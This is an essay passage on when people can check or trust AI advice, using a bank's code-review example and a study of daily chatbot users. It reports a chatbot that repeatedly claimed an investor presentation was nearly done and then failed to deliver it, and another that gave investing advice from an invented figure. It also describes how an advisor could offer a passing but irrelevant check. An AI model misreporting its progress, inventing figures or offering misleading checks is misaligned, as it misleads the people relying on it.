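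Code is in between. If the bank's system flags a change as unsafe, it could supply a test payment that makes the software charge a customer twice. The reviewer can run the test and see the double charge, whatever she thinks of machines. If the system rates a change as safe, no single test can show that it is right. She could ask for a formal proof that the software meets its specification, but somebody would first have to write a complete specification, and any mistake in it would carry over to the proof.

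A failed check doesn't always mean the advice is wrong, either. On some of the British mammograms, the AI marked the wrong place but the woman did have cancer. Similarly, if the test payment goes through normally, there may still be a flaw elsewhere in the code.

### When the same techniques make bad advice easier to accept

Someone who wanted people to follow bad advice could also use nearly all of these techniques. Describing the AI modestly would put people at ease, and letting them make a token adjustment to the advice would make the decision feel like their own. Hiding the source would keep them from checking its track record. Checkable answers are the hardest to abuse, but an advisor could still offer a check that passes but proves something irrelevant.

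Feeling in control can keep people using an AI they know makes mistakes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and home visits. Many felt AI had made them more capable of shaping their own lives, and this often mattered more to them than its errors.

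One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. Ten hours before the meeting, after several messages saying it was nearly done, the chatbot failed to produce it. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student who got investing advice based on an invented figure laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the chatbot. Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so their study left out people who had given up on AI after a bad mistake. But those who stayed show that a person can feel empowered by an advisor and keep using it while expecting it to be wrong.

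The bank can test which effect a technique has on its own reviewers by using old changes to the payment software whose flaws it already knows. Reviewers could judge these changes with and without the technique, seeing some verdicts from the system that the bank knows are wrong. If the technique leads reviewers to accept more of the system's correct warnings but also to approve more of the changes it wrongly called safe, the bank can weigh the flaws caught against the flaws let through before using the technique on live software.
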